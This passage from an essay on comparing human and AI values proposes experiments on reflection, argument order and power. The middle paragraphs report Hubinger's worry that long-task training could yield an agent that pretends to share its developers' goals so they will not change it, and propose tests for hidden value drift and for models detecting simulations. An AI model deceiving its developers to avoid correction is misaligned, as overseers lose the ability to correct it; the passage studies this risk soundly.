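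A better experiment would have people and models actually reflect. Researchers could record the verdicts of several hundred people and several models on the same dilemmas, give them all the same facts and arguments over a month, and then record their verdicts again. They would calculate the human baseline $B$ for each person before and after. If $B$ typically rose, reflection would be bringing people closer to one another than to the machine. The arguments should be written by people who aren't participants, because a model that argued with Ruth might persuade her of its own view and so appear to converge with her.

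The order of the arguments might also matter. Researchers can start many copies of a model from the same state and give each one the arguments in a different order. If the copies reach very different verdicts, the model doesn't have a single set of extrapolated values to compare with Ruth's. Nobody can copy Ruth, but researchers could randomly assign people to groups that receive the arguments in different orders, and see whether the groups' verdicts differ. Carlsmith mentions the hypothesis that people would deliberately avoid conclusions that depend on such accidents. The experiment could test whether they do so over a month, but not over a century.

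Further training may change a model's values before it can reflect on them. This is a large part of why Hubinger remains worried about future systems, even though he thinks current ones are mostly well aligned. He is most concerned about training models for long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. This training could produce an agent with settled goals of its own, which would pretend to share its developers' goals so that they wouldn't change it. Early in 2024, he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and he still considers it the most worrying possibility.

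*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* presents Adrià Garriga-Alonso as Hubinger's opponent in this debate. Garriga-Alonso thinks current models are already naturally aligned and each generation can help align the next. Hubinger replied that the gap in ability between successive generations is growing, which would make each step harder. Another commenter disputed that the usual measures show a growing gap.

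Their disagreement is easier to test than the one about ideal reflection. Researchers could train copies of a model to run a simulated business for a long time, rewarding some copies only for profit and others for profit without deception. They could then compare the copies' values with those of the original model and of a fixed group of people. If the values of the copies rewarded only for profit became less similar to the people's, even on questions unrelated to business, that would support Hubinger's concern. If their values appeared unchanged, that would be some evidence for Garriga-Alonso's view, provided the researchers also examined the networks' internal activity and found no signs that the models were hiding a change.

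The effects of power are the hardest part to study. An experiment can give a model control over a simulated country, but the model may detect the simulation, and nobody can ethically give it a real country. Many people have gained great power, but they were rarely typical beforehand and had little time for reflection. Researchers could at least replace general questions about importance with choices like the division of the ten units, and raise the stakes step by step. If Ruth always kept some of both goods while the machine gave up one of them entirely once the stakes were high enough, researchers would have found a difference that did not show up in the matching answers about importance.
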